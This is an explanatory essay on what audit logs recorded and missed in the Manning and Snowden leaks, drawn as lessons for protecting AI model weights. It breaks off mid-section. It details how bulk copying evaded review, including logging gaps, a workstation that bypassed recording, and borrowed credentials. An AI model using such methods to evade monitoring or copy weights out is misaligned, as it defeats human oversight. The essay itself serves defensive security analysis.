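# Audit trails in the Manning and Snowden leaks, and what they imply for guarding AI model weights

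## The two leaks and what an audit trail can do

Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden made two of the largest leaks of classified documents in US history. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic records to the publisher WikiLeaks in 2010. Snowden was a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. He copied files from the agency's networks in 2012 and 2013 and gave some of them to journalists. Both were insiders, people with legitimate access to a system who may misuse it. Nobody stopped either of them while they were copying files.

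The computers Manning and Snowden used kept records of some of what they did. An audit trail, or log, is a computer system's record of who or what did something and when. After the leaks, the government extended its logging and introduced rules requiring two people for certain sensitive acts. AI companies now face a related problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and some employees need access to them to do their work. A military court and a congressional committee have examined the two leaks in detail, which makes them useful cases for working out what logs can contribute to guarding weights.

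### Manning, 2009–2010

Manning joined the Army in 2007 and deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq in October 2009. (Court records use her former name, Bradley Manning, alone or beside her present one.) According to the Army Court of Criminal Appeals' opinion in *United States v. Manning*, published on FindLaw, she downloaded reports of attacks and other incidents, indexed them and plotted them on maps. Bulk downloading was therefore part of her job, which by all accounts she did very well for her rank. She got the reports over SIPRNET, the military's network for secret information, which also gave her access to assessments of detainees at Guantánamo Bay and to State Department cables.

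Classified networks have no ordinary connection to the internet, so an insider usually needs a physical medium to take data out. Manning used compact discs. Captain Steven Lim, her senior intelligence officer in Iraq, told a December 2011 hearing that unmarked discs lay strewn about the classified work space and that soldiers could easily copy data, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Testimony in Manning's WikiLeaks case shows breadth of evidence*. Manning copied the incident reports from both wars to a disc, took it to her quarters, moved the contents to her laptop and then to a memory card, and uploaded them to WikiLeaks in January 2010 while on leave in Maryland. In later online chats she described bringing in a rewritable disc labelled "Lady Gaga", erasing the music and writing the files in its place.

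Over the next months she also leaked the video of a US helicopter attack in Baghdad, about 700 detainee assessments, an investigation into an airstrike, and the cables. She installed wget, a program that fetches large numbers of files in the background, and used it to download about 250,000 cables. WikiLeaks published the helicopter video in April 2010 and began releasing the main body of cables that November. MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014) puts the total at more than 700,000 documents, plus some video.

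Manning was already in custody when most of this appeared. On 20 May 2010 she began chatting over an encrypted service with Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her to law enforcement on 25 May, and the Army had confined her by about 30 May. In February 2013 she told the military court that she had decided on her own to send the material, according to FAS's *Manning Statement*. A military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison that August, and President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017.

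### Snowden, 2012–2013

Most of the public chronology of Snowden's copying comes from the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The review is hostile to Snowden, and its evidence is partly second-hand because committee staff did not interview him or his NSA colleagues, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. For dates and jobs, however, it draws largely on the NSA's own timeline.

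Snowden worked for the CIA from 2006, moved to NSA contract work in 2009, and arrived at the NSA's Hawaii station at the end of March 2012 as a systems administrator employed by Dell. Administrators are the standard example of privileged users, people with more access than ordinary work requires. His duties included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. The committee dates the start of his mass downloads to 12 July 2012. Like Manning, he used wget, but it was already on the network for administrators' legitimate use. He also searched other employees' personal network drives and, by the committee's account, asked several colleagues for their security credentials to get information he couldn't otherwise access.

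He wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald under a pseudonym in December 2012 and contacted the filmmaker Laura Poitras the following month. In late March 2013 he took a job as an analyst with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. On 15 May he told his supervisor that he needed two weeks off for medical treatment, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. His leave ended on 31 May, and Booz Allen began looking for him on Monday 3 June because he had not returned to work. It reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day Greenwald published the first article.

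Within days the press had reported that US agencies were collecting millions of phone records and monitoring internet data. On 9 June the Guardian posted a video in which Snowden named himself as the source. DW's *Ex-CIA man revealed PRISM* (2013) and BBC News' *Edward Snowden was NSA Prism leak source* both note that the newspaper did so at his request. He flew on to Moscow two weeks later and stayed in Russia.

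The House Intelligence Committee estimates that Snowden exfiltrated about 1.5 million documents, meaning he moved them out of the place where the rules allowed them to be. By August 2016, press outlets had published or referred to less than 0.1 per cent of them.

### What one log entry proves

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes guidance on computer security, devotes a chapter of its introductory handbook to the subject. According to NIST's *Audit Trails*, a record of an event should in general give the time, the user ID, the program or command, and the result. An invented entry, with the workstation and the file added, might look like this:

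```
14 Mar 02:14:07  ws-07  user=jsmith  program=wget  action=read  file=/reports/0417.doc  result=success
```

If the entry is genuine and the clock was right, it establishes that at 2.14 in the morning a copy of wget, running under the account "jsmith" on workstation 07, read report 0417. Even the program's name can matter in court. The appeals court upheld Manning's conviction for exceeding her authorised access to a computer because she had used wget to bypass the State Department's portal and fetch cables straight from the server (FindLaw). The court remarked that it would have faced a different question if she had clicked through the portal for each of the seventy-five cables at issue.

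The entry does not prove that Smith was at the keyboard. A colleague who knew the password, or who sat down at an unlocked machine, would have produced the same line. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, written for the builders of secure government systems, calls for enough detail to trace an event to a specific individual or process. An account name meets that standard only if one person has sole use of the account, and Snowden's requests for colleagues' credentials show how easily that assumption fails. A door log showing Smith in the building at 2 a.m. would make it more likely that he was at the keyboard, while one showing him elsewhere would strongly suggest that someone else was.

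The line also doesn't record whether Smith was allowed to read the report, or why he did. If his job is to read reports, this entry resembles thousands of innocent ones, and the hour is unusual only if he doesn't work nights. NIST acknowledges that access controls cannot stop people from using resources they are authorised to use, and that an organisation can only examine afterwards what they did with them.

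For investigating a leak, the largest gap in an audit trail is that a record of someone opening a file doesn't show whether they removed it. Smith may have read the report and closed it, or written it to a disc five minutes later. To find out which, investigators would need a separate record of what the workstation wrote to removable media. Even proof that someone removed a file doesn't show that they gave it to anyone. Forensic examiners found traces of some 74,000 military email addresses on Manning's own computer, but prosecutors offered no evidence at trial that she had passed them to WikiLeaks.

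A log entry may also be altered after the system writes it. An intruder may edit the log to hide what happened, and a privileged user may already have the permissions to do so. To guard against this, NIST recommends digital signatures or write-once storage, and adds that the staff who maintain access permissions may not need to see the logs.

### Recording, reviewing and acting

People often describe a network as "monitored" when they know only that it keeps logs. Monitoring involves three separate steps. The system records an entry, a person or program reviews it, and someone with authority acts on it, for example by questioning the user, suspending the account or halting the transfer. An organisation can do one step thoroughly and skip the next.

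Recording activity takes fewer resources than reviewing the records, and some organisations keep logs only in case something goes wrong, leaving them unread until then. NIST warns that even the best audit trail is "of limited value without timely review", but says that manual review in real time is almost never feasible on a large system with many users, because of the volume of records. If a system records every file read, someone who downloads 250,000 cables leaves 250,000 entries, mixed in with everyone else's.

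Software therefore has to review most of the entries. Some tools remove entries of little security interest, such as those from nightly backups, which may halve the volume. Others compare users' activity with their own habits and flag departures, such as a log-in at half past four in the morning by an employee who normally starts at nine. Still others search for a known suspicious sequence, such as repeated failed log-ins. User activity monitoring is software of this kind that records what an identified person does on a network and flags unusual behaviour for review. It depends on a sound baseline of usual behaviour, which is hard to establish for an analyst who downloads reports all day or an administrator whose job is to move files.

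Somebody still needs to follow up on a flag. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed, without any special software, that Snowden's network drive held far more than most employees' drives. The only follow-up was a question to Snowden, who gave an explanation consistent with his job and continued copying.

### Five jobs

Official guidance credits audit trails with several benefits. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* describes using them to "detect and deter"; NIST lists accountability, reconstruction of events, intrusion detection and analysis of technical problems. For leaks by insiders, it is more useful to consider five jobs separately, since a log may do one well and another not at all.

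**Deterring.** A log may discourage a person from starting. NIST holds that users are less likely to get around security rules if they know the system records their actions. This is deterrence by identification, in which the person expects to be named and punished. A log by itself cannot provide deterrence by denial, in which the person expects the attempt to fail, so it does little to deter someone who, like Snowden, plans to name himself.

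To raise an alarm, the log has to record the copying, and someone has to review it while the copying is still going on. NIST gives the example of a personnel clerk who prints far more records than the average user. It also notes that real-time detection aims mainly at outsiders trying to get in, who tend to produce failed log-ins and other events that stand out. An insider's log-in succeeds, so it would not stand out in this way.

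**Helping to stop the act.** A log entry can trigger an automatic block or give a supervisor grounds to suspend an account, but another control has to stop the transfer. Two-person control requires two authorised people for a sensitive act; after the Snowden leak, Congress directed the NSA to apply such a rule to its most privileged administrators. An agency may also limit the use of removable media to data transfer agents, who are authorised to use it to move data on or off a classified system. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. Each of these controls can prevent a theft even when nobody reads the logs, and it is easy to credit the logs for their effects.

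**Identifying the person** can happen after the leak, so speed matters much less. It requires each person to have their own account, and it works best when few people had access to the leaked material.

**Reconstructing the scope** of a leak means working out exactly what the leaker took. Of all the uses of an audit trail, this one needs the most complete record. A single entry may be enough to identify a person, but an inventory of the loss requires every entry from every system the person touched, including records of removal as well as reading. If the inventory is uncertain, the victim has to assume the worst. Out of caution, the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents attributed to Snowden to determine the greatest damage their loss could have done.

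In both cases, the leaker was publicly identified because somebody talked. Lamo went to the authorities about Manning, and Snowden identified himself on camera. Logs could still be useful, since a confession has to stand up in court and an agency has to find out what it has lost. The main question is which of the five jobs the records of 2010 and 2013 did, and which better records could have done. The answer matters to an AI company deciding how much effort to put into logging access to its weights and how much into making them hard to copy.

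## What the logs showed about Manning's downloads

At least seven government systems kept some record of what Manning's computers did on the classified network, and the computers themselves held further traces. Army investigators collected these records after her arrest and relied on them in court.

Most of the figures come from Special Agent David Shaver, the lead examiner in the Army's computer crime unit, who testified at a preliminary hearing in December 2011 and again at the trial in June 2013. The public could not read the court's filings at the time, so the 2011 figures come from spectators' notes. *Witness* (O'Brien, 2011) collects notes on all of Shaver's appearances, and *Transcript* (O'Brien) contains an anonymous journalist's account of one day's hearing. The notes contradict one another in places. For the trial, the prosecution and defence signed stipulations, which are agreed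 statements of what a witness would say. Several of these stipulations came from the people who ran the logging systems and are the best source on how each log worked.

### The workstations and the unit

Manning used two computers on SIPRNET, both of which she shared with Sergeant Chad Madaras. Shaver called an Alienware machine Manning's primary computer and a Dell her secondary one. Each computer had its own IP address, the number that identifies it on a network. Users had their own password-protected profiles, but most logs elsewhere on the network recorded only the IP address, so an entry could identify the computer but not who was using it.

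The unit had disabled the USB ports on both machines, but both had software for burning CDs, so data could still be copied out on disc. Manning's roommate, Specialist Eric Baker, testified that she kept writable discs in their quarters and that nobody had ever told him soldiers couldn't have CDs there.

The unit also placed few restrictions on what analysts did on the machines. In January 2010 Captain Lim, on instructions from headquarters, gave the analysts a link to the State Department's cable database, which required no password. Analysts watched and discussed the video of the helicopter attack that Manning later leaked. According to *Summary of the Trial Session on June 10, 2013* (O'Brien, 2013), testimony established that the download program wget did not need administrator privileges and that no specific rule stopped analysts from putting programs on their desktops. Defence lawyers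 accepted that Manning had used wget but called it a common tool, Courthouse News reported. Shaver himself agreed that wget was a data-mining tool and that data mining was a key part of an analyst's job.

### Searches on Intelink

Intelink was the intelligence agencies' search engine for classified networks. Stephen Buchanan, the NSA contractor responsible for its security, described its logs in his *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013). Each entry recorded the IP address, the time, the page requested, whether the request succeeded, the amount of data returned and the browser. The search terms appeared in the page's web address. For example, one line from 29 November 2009 showed that someone at the Dell had searched for "hqda" using Firefox.

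Shaver checked these logs for particular words and found more than 100 searches for "WikiLeaks" from the Dell between 1 December 2009 and 8 March 2010. He also found eight queries about the "retention of interrogation video", beginning on 28 November. Someone searched for "Iceland" from the Alienware between 9 January and 21 April. On Manning's external drive, examiners found a text file, created on 30 November 2009, with contact details in Iceland for Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks.

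The searches had an innocent explanation at the time, though they look damning in hindsight. WikiLeaks was a legitimate subject for an intelligence analyst, and Army counterintelligence had written a report in 2008 on the threat it might pose. The Intelink logs showed one successful visit to that report, on 1 December 2009, but not whether the visitor read it. The server that hosted the report kept its own log, and Sean Chamberlin's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) confirms that this log contained entries from both workstations, again identified only by IP address. The full record of searches ran to hundreds of pages, much of it plausibly related to work in Iraq.

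It was also unclear who had typed the searches. Reuters' *Tech experts tie WikiLeaks soldier to database breach* (2013) reported more than 800 from Manning's computer. When her lawyer said Shaver didn't know who had made them, Shaver answered, "Correct." Reuters also reported that witnesses had traced the activity to her user name. Buchanan made a narrower statement, that Intelink didn't track users by login at the time and that people could search without an account.

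The Open Source Center, a searchable government service smaller than Intelink, required analysts to have an account. Its log tied searches to the user name "bradass87", which Manning also used in her online chats with Adrian Lamo. According to the 2011 notes, that account had searched for "WikiLeaks" and "Iceland" about 30 times each, though a report of the 2013 testimony gives somewhat lower numbers. These few dozen entries are better evidence of who was searching than the hundreds in the Intelink log, because they name an account.

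### Copying the cables

Two logs recorded the traffic between Manning's workstations and the State Department's cable server, called Net-Centric Diplomacy. Neither recorded which cables she took.

CENTAUR was a system for tracking traffic on military networks. James Downey's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) makes clear that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs those networks, operated it, although the hearing notes attribute it to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Like an itemised telephone bill, its logs listed which two computers communicated, when, for how long and how much data passed, but not the content. In one entry that Downey explained, the Dell received 1,305,267 bytes from another address in just under two minutes on 19 December 2009. CENTAUR collected data only at certain routers, and SIPRNET had relatively few of them, so there would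 be no record of a workstation in Iraq copying files from a server in the same part of the network.

The State Department's firewall between SIPRNET and the cable server logged every connection it allowed. Gerald Mundy's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) describes log entries that recorded the time, the source address and the firewall's action. Shaver testified that this log showed him only that a connection had occurred, not what had passed over it.

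By his account, the firewall log showed about 800,000 connections to the cable server between 7 March 2010 and the end of May. CENTAUR showed 11.2 gigabytes moving over three months. The notes also preserve some of the daily figures that prosecutors put on screen:

| Date in 2010 | Connections (firewall log) | Data moved (CENTAUR) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | 52,135 | 1,299 MB |
| 29 March | not in the notes | 2,236 MB |
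| 30 March | not in the notes | 2,677 MB |
| 31 March | 77,573 | 2,217 MB |
| 1 April | 57,274 | 1,399 MB |
| 5 April | 78,738 | not in the notes |
| 8 April | 73,091 | not in the notes |
| 9 April | 95,057 | not in the notes |
| 5 May | 53,440 | not in the notes |

The Army detained Manning on 26 May, 80 days after the count begins. The 800,000 connections over that period averaged roughly 10,000 a day, or one every nine seconds around the clock, but they were spread very unevenly. The seven days with counts in the table account for about three-fifths of the total, and Shaver said that some days had very few connections. He also mentioned a day in early April with about 149,000. No analyst clicks through cables at that speed, and Shaver thought the traffic was probably automated, according to *Content, access, and value of the State Department cables* (Fuller, 2013), a report published by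 Manning's support network.

The copying stood out much less by volume. Cables are short text documents, and 11.2 gigabytes would fit on about sixteen CDs. Even the busiest day's traffic would have fit on one DVD. A reviewer counting connections from each workstation to each server would have seen something conspicuous, but might have missed it by looking only for very large transfers. It is hard to say how conspicuous it was, because Shaver examined only the traffic of Manning's workstations and had no figures for her colleagues' machines.

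A connection does not correspond to a document either. The total number of connections is about three times the 251,287 cables that WikiLeaks released, and the defence established that the 149,000 connections in one day could include failed attempts. The two logs also don't seem to match for 9 April. On the three days for which the table has both figures, connections averaged about 25 to 29 kilobytes each. At that rate, the 95,057 connections on 9 April should have moved some 2.4 gigabytes, enough to make it the second-busiest day by volume. But 9 April is not among the top five days in the CENTAUR figures, which prosecutors had sorted from largest to smallest. Either many of that day's connections failed or CENTAUR missed part of the traffic, in which case 11.2 gigabytes is an underestimate. Shaver told the trial that CENTAUR's logs had significant gaps, and Fuller reports that system failures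 probably caused them.

The sources also disagree on which workstation made the connections. In the notes of 19 December 2011, Shaver first assigns the firewall records to the Alienware, then attributes all 800,000 connections to the Dell. The 2013 material doesn't resolve this. Mundy supplied firewall logs for both addresses, and his sample entry has the Dell connecting on 14 February. Fuller refers only to "Manning's computer". Shaver found traces of wget on the Alienware, so it seems the more likely source of most of the traffic, but this is an inference from the software, not the connection counts.

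### The missing server log

The cable server kept the log that investigators most needed. For each successful request, it recorded the computer's address, the time and the item requested, according to Albert Janek's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013). With a complete copy, investigators could have listed the cables each workstation had fetched.

Kirk Ellis's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) records that he and a colleague copied the server's logs on 15 June 2010 but found no entries between July 2009 and 30 April 2010. Ellis called this an "electronic recording gap"; Shaver attributed it to a problem with the server. The missing months include all of the heavy traffic in late March and early April. The surviving logs from early May show the Alienware computer downloading large numbers of files with wget, but most of the copying was over by then.

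For the earlier months, investigators had to work from traces on the computers. The most useful was a spreadsheet called "backup.xls" on the Alienware. Its first sheet, labelled "Wget", listed about 10,000 cable numbers, each beside the command that would download it. A second sheet listed cables from March and April 2010, with the figure 251,288 in the top corner, one more than the number WikiLeaks released. A third sheet covered May. The spreadsheet suggests that somebody had kept count of the cables and was going back for newer ones. This is strong evidence of a plan to copy the whole collection, but the spreadsheet doesn't record which cables were taken out of the building.

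Other finds were harder to interpret. A file on the Alienware called "files.zip" held about 10,000 cables that WikiLeaks never published. Shaver thought they went unpublished because the file was corrupt, though he could not tell when it had become corrupt. On the Dell he found more than 100,000 cables in the remains of a deleted file. He couldn't date the file or connect it to a user's profile, and he found no script that could have produced it.

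### Detainee files and an airstrike report

Investigators could sometimes make up for one record's weaknesses by combining it with another. Shaver dated the first use of wget to early March 2010, apparently 7 March, when it fetched assessments of Guantánamo detainees. On the same day, CENTAUR recorded 533 megabytes passing between one of the workstations and the server that held the assessments. Only four complete assessments remained on the Alienware, but a browser file contained hundreds of detainee serial numbers. Shaver's team recreated the download script and ran it, and the results matched the files on WikiLeaks.

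Manning's copy of wget could also be traced from one network to another. On 3 May, someone using her profile on an unclassified computer searched Google for the program and downloaded it. The next day, a copy appeared under her profile on the Alienware. The two copies had the same hash, a value computed from a file's contents and used to identify it, so Shaver could testify that they were the same file. The Alienware had already held an earlier copy of wget.

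US Central Command, which ran the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, kept the investigation into the airstrike in Farah province on a shared web server. Jacob Grant's *Stipulation of Expected Testimony* (2013) explains that the server logged when users opened documents but did not record the addresses of outside computers. The log alone could therefore show that someone had downloaded a file, but not who. But Internet Explorer on the Alienware kept a history that users could not delete, and it showed Manning's profile opening a presentation on the airstrike at 13:12:24 on 10 April 2010. The server's log showed only one download of that presentation, so the two records together linked the download to Manning's profile.

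Such comparisons could also help the defence. Shaver's earliest evidence of the Farah files on the Alienware dated from April, but WikiLeaks had announced in January that it had encrypted videos of US bomb strikes. Examiners found a video from the same Central Command folder on a computer seized from an Energy Department laboratory, where it had arrived on 15 December 2009. Shaver agreed that this video differed from the one on Manning's workstation. Central Command's surviving logs began on 1 December 2009, so they could not show whether somebody had downloaded it in November. The logs also lacked outside addresses, so they could not have identified the computer anyway.

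### From the workstation to WikiLeaks

None of the network logs recorded the burning of a disc. As far as they showed, secret documents had moved from one secret computer to another, which the rules allowed. Shaver accepted under cross-examination that the workstations had authorisation to reach every server in question. He also accepted that he couldn't show that the cables on the Dell had gone anywhere else. Mundy's statement adds that Manning had not used any tool to defeat the firewall. (Neither the firewall nor the cable server made the distinction between wget and the portal on which the appeals court later relied.)

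Most of the evidence that Manning took the files out and passed them on came from her own equipment. Mark Johnson, a contractor who worked for Shaver, examined her laptop. The CD-burning software on the classified workstations named each disc by its date and time. Johnson found a list of these names on the laptop, dated from 15 February to 4 May 2010, that matched discs burned on the workstations. He also recovered about 16,000 cables from the remains of deleted files, along with messages confirming uploads to WikiLeaks.

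A memory card found at Manning's aunt's house held about 91,000 reports from Afghanistan and 400,000 from Iraq. Shaver compared them line by line with what WikiLeaks had published and concluded that the card's reports were the source files. He could not say who had handled the card between Iraq and the house.

This evidence could easily have been lost. In late January 2010, somebody had reinstalled the laptop's operating system and erased its drive, then started overwriting the free space but apparently stopped before finishing. Without the laptop and the card, the government would have had ample proof of bulk downloading from two shared workstations, but much less proof that Manning had removed anything. Doubts about who had used the workstations mattered less because she had told Lamo what she did and pleaded guilty to some of the lesser charges before the trial.

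The forensic record was also incomplete. Shaver had not fully analyzed the other computers in the office for forensic evidence and did not know how many there were, so he could not say whether Manning's colleagues had wget too. O'Brien notes that those machines were later destroyed. The Army had also re-imaged the Alienware in March 2010, wiping it and installing a fresh copy of its software, which probably removed some traces of earlier activity.

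### Who was reading the logs

Four of the stipulations describe what the people in charge of a log routinely did with it:

| Log | Described by | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Intelink | Buchanan | Review at least once a week, to check that the system was writing entries properly |
| State Department firewall | Mundy | Daily checks that the system was collecting data as expected |
| State Department cable server | Janek | Review about once a quarter, typically to see how many organisations were using the service |
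| CENTAUR | Downey | Traffic analysis, plus scheduled scripts and tips to find suspicious activity |

People reviewed these logs, in one case every day. The reviews of the Intelink and firewall logs were mainly to check that the logging worked, and the quarterly review of the cable server measured its popularity. None of the four witnesses describes anyone whose job was to look for an authorised user copying an unusual number of documents.

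CENTAUR came closest. Its analysts were looking for threats, and Downey considered the data very useful for detecting suspicious activity, but it did not alert them automatically. They had to write scripts to search for a pattern, so they had to know which pattern they wanted. The agency also ran detection tools that raised alerts in near real time, but Downey's examples of what triggered them are visits to blocked websites and to servers known to host malicious software. A workstation in Iraq downloading cables from a State Department server fits neither description. Downey became involved in the Manning case after his agency had launched an initiative to combine several data sources and look for insider threats on SIPRNET.

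Responsibility was also divided among agencies. The cable server belonged to the State Department. Its chief technology officer, Charlie Wisecarver, testified that anyone with SIPRNET access could use the server and that nothing prevented users from downloading cables, according to Fuller. Most of the people downloading cables worked outside the department. A department official who noticed 95,057 connections in a day would have had an IP address but needed the Army's help to learn who used the computer and whether their work required the connections. Manning's supervisors knew what her job was, but other agencies held the logs that would have shown how much she was copying.

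The ten-month gap in the cable server's log is perhaps the clearest sign of how little attention the log received. That was long enough for about three quarterly reviews. Either nobody carried them out, or the reviewers missed the problem or failed to fix it. Janek, who worked on the database for about a year, said that as far as he knew it had operated as designed the whole time.

The State Department had a reason to look at its logs before Lamo came forward. According to O'Brien, the Army's lead case agent, Mark Mander, testified that the department was investigating the disclosure of a cable from its Reykjavik embassy before the Army's criminal investigators became involved. In her summary of his testimony, O'Brien does not say whether the department searched its logs for that cable. If it had, the server could not have listed the computers that requested the cable between July 2009 and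 the end of April 2010.

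## What NSA could and could not reconstruct about Snowden's copying

Army investigators could compare Manning's downloads with the laptop and memory card that had carried the files away. In June 2013 the NSA had no such devices to examine, because Snowden had taken his copies to Hong Kong, so its investigators had to start from records on the agency's own networks. They established which tools he had used, whose files he had searched and which desk he had used to get data out. But Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, later conceded that the agency had no accurate way to count what Snowden took.

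### How he gathered the files

The House Intelligence Committee's report gives the fullest public description of the copying. Its footnotes on the technical steps mostly cite papers the NSA prepared, including one from October 2014 on Snowden's methods. Its description of what his colleagues saw relies on second-hand accounts from an NSA lawyer and a security official. The technical account is therefore better sourced, although it comes from the NSA, which Snowden had embarrassed.

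The committee found that none of his methods required advanced computer skills. He began with wget and a similar program called DownThemAll, and gave both programs lists of web addresses. Where internal pages were numbered in sequence, he wrote a short script to generate their addresses. The programs then collected whatever was at each address, on the NSA's networks and on the classified web pages of other intelligence agencies.

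In February 2014, officials had given the New York Times a slightly different account. They described a "web crawler", a program that moves from page to page by following links, according to the Times story that The Durango Herald carried as *Snowden used low-cost tool to best NSA*. Common Dreams (2014) relayed a report that Snowden had told the software which subjects to look for and how far to follow the links. Such a crawler would be more selective than a script that counts upwards through page numbers. The committee insists that he wasn't selective and that neither of his programs targeted material about privacy. In both accounts, he collected many documents he had never opened.

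Some of the network drives Snowden searched belonged to colleagues involved in hiring for a job he had applied for, and he looked for personnel files on them. He had already taken the questions and answers for an entrance test to the NSA's hacking unit, and he later passed that test. At least some of his copying therefore seems to have been unrelated to a leak.

Snowden first stored what he gathered on his own network drive, which a fellow administrator asked him about in 2012. The committee describes only that conversation. But officials told the Times that the agency had briefly challenged him, and Scripps News' *Snowden used common low-cost tool to access NSA files* reports that NSA officials questioned him more than once. He reportedly told them that he was backing up files and moving information, which administrators do all the time.

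The NSA's alerts for abnormal network traffic also missed Snowden's copying, because his duties already involved heavy data transfers. He had permission to move data around the network, though not to collect it for removal, so the first stage of his leak looked like ordinary work, as Manning's had.

Even the date on which the copying began is open to dispute, because a log could date each transfer precisely without showing whether Snowden made it for his employer. The committee puts the first mass downloads on 12 July 2012. Dawn's *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013) cites a Reuters report that he began downloading documents about surveillance in April, within weeks of arriving in Hawaii. Emptywheel's *Working Thread*, a page-by-page critique of the committee's review by the journalist Marcy Wheeler, says Snowden has described the July downloads as part of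 transferring documents.

### Getting them out

In late August 2012, about six weeks after the committee's starting date, Snowden asked for a "thin-on-thick" workstation, an ordinary computer that ran a virtual desktop. NSA Hawaii was using these machines as a stopgap while it replaced its ordinary desktop computers, known as thick clients, with thin clients, which only display a desktop that runs on a server. Thin-on-thick machines were common at the site, so he needed no special approval to get one.

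The choice mattered because Snowden knew how the logging worked. According to the committee, the NSA's networks recorded every action a user took on a thick client while it was connected to the network. The thin-on-thick arrangement opened a loophole, and the committee found no evidence that the agency knew about it. The government has kept the details classified. The committee's footnotes mention a working CD drive and USB drive, and Wheeler notes that Snowden could download data without a second person present. The words "while connected to the network" might mean the machine could copy files unrecorded after somebody disconnected it, but this is a guess.

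When Snowden became an analyst for Booz Allen in spring 2013, his new desk didn't have a thin-on-thick machine, so he went back after hours to his old desk, a twenty-minute drive away, to take files out. The committee says his new job gave him no reason to go there. These visits are easier to interpret than his downloads, since administrators have many reasons to move files, but an analyst has little reason to use his old desk in another building at night.

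### The missing software in Hawaii

After Manning's leak, the White House set up a task force to tighten access to classified information. One of its initiatives for the intelligence agencies was software that would monitor what users did on every classified system and detect unusual behaviour. A division of the defence company Raytheon made the NSA's version. Other government sites had begun installing such software well before Snowden joined Booz Allen, but the Hawaii site had not. An official told Reuters this was mainly because the site's network connection lacked the bandwidth to run the software comfortably. The NSA declined to discuss its schedule (Dawn).

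The first of the gap's two consequences was that supervisors got no warning. According to GBH (2013), which summarises a New York Times report from that December, the missing system would have notified them that Snowden was accessing large numbers of highly classified files. One official later claimed that his crawler would probably have been caught at any other site.

The lack of this software also hampered the investigation. The software would have let the agency see which parts of its networks an employee was visiting at any given time. Without it, senior officials told the Times, investigators remained "in the dark about the extent of the data breach" and had concluded that they might never know all of it. NDTV quotes one official as saying that they had spent "hundreds and hundreds of man-hours" on the reconstruction and still did not know everything Snowden had taken.

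The Hawaii network did keep logs. The committee's remark about thick clients shows that it recorded a good deal, and investigators could not have later reconstructed the copying without those records. Public accounts are vague about where the software was missing. Reuters describes a building that opened in January 2012, but Snowden and the other technical support staff had stayed in an older underground site, and he apparently removed the files there. Other reports mention only the Hawaii facility. James Clapper, who oversaw the intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged in general terms that the Hawaii station was less secure than the NSA's headquarters in Maryland.

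### Other people's credentials

A memo that the NSA sent to Congress on 10 February 2014 describes the best-documented case of Snowden using a colleague's credentials. According to MPR News' *NSA*, a civilian employee told the FBI that he had let Snowden use his digital certificate to reach classified information on the agency's network that Snowden could not access himself. Snowden secretly captured the employee's password as he typed it in, and gained still wider access. The NSA revoked the employee's clearance, and he resigned in January 2014. A military employee and a contractor also lost their access, but the memo does not explain what they had done.

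Snowden had said the month before that he never stole any passwords, "nor did I trick an army of co-workers". The denial is hard to reconcile with the memo, although the memo describes only one colleague. The number of people involved is much less certain. The committee refers to "several" colleagues. A source told Reuters in November 2013 that Snowden might have persuaded between 20 and 25 people to give him their logins, according to a repost by Legal Insurrection. That figure comes from one unnamed person, and the committee did not repeat it, though it had every reason to.

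Snowden's use of colleagues' credentials also meant that the logs recorded some of his activity under their names. Investigators would have had to go through each lender's records and decide which entries were Snowden's, perhaps by checking the workstation and the time. If a colleague had lent a password and not admitted it, investigators might not have known to check that colleague's records.

### Deleted logs, or logs that never existed

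In August 2013, unnamed officials gave a more flattering explanation for the agency's difficulties. They told the Associated Press that Snowden had made "sophisticated efforts to cover his digital trail by deleting or bypassing electronic logs" that would have shown what he viewed or downloaded, a story CBS News carried as *Edward Snowden's digital maneuvers still stumping U.S. government*. The Times reported in December that he had also hacked through firewalls protecting parts of the system.

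Other officials told NBC that same August that the NSA could not audit its systems well and had done too little to divide its data into separate compartments, which let an administrator roam freely (Government Executive, *An 'Overwhelmed' NSA Still Doesn't Know What Snowden Took*). By February 2014, investigators had concluded that the operation was "hardly sophisticated" and should have been easy to detect (The Durango Herald). The committee took much the same view in 2016. It was hostile to Snowden, and accusing him of erasing logs or hacking firewalls would have helped its case, but it makes neither accusation in its published text.

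Distinguishing between deleting logs and bypassing them resolves much of the disagreement. The thin-on-thick workstation was a way to bypass the logs. Using it required knowing where the agency was and wasn't recording, which an administrator could learn on the job. Clapper's description of Snowden as "pretty skilled at staying below the radar" is consistent with this. Deleting logs is a more serious charge, and there is little public evidence for it beyond what anonymous officials said in 2013. Those officials may have been mistaken. An investigator who finds no entries can't immediately tell whether somebody erased them or the system never wrote them, and in the first weeks of a crisis it would be natural to suspect the leaker of erasing them.

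Alexander said in 2013 that the NSA could "audit the actions of our people 100%", and critics contrasted this with the news that the agency still didn't know what Snowden had taken, as in Techdirt's *US Still Can't Figure Out What Snowden Took* (2013). The contrast is slightly unfair, because Alexander was defending the surveillance programmes, and gave the example that only 35 analysts had authority to query a database of phone records. Snowden mostly copied internal documents from web pages and shared drives, and an agency could log every query to a sensitive database while keeping poor records of access to its internal documents. But when a television interviewer asked Alexander if he understood why the system "did not blink red" before Snowden left Hawaii, he replied, "No, I don't," according to ABC News' *NSA Chief Keith Alexander* (2013).

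### Reached, downloaded and removed

The committee states that Snowden removed 1.5 million documents from NSANet, the agency's internal network, and JWICS, the intelligence agencies' shared network for top-secret material. The number is rounded, since the committee writes "more than 1.5 million" in some places and "nearly 1.5 million" in another.

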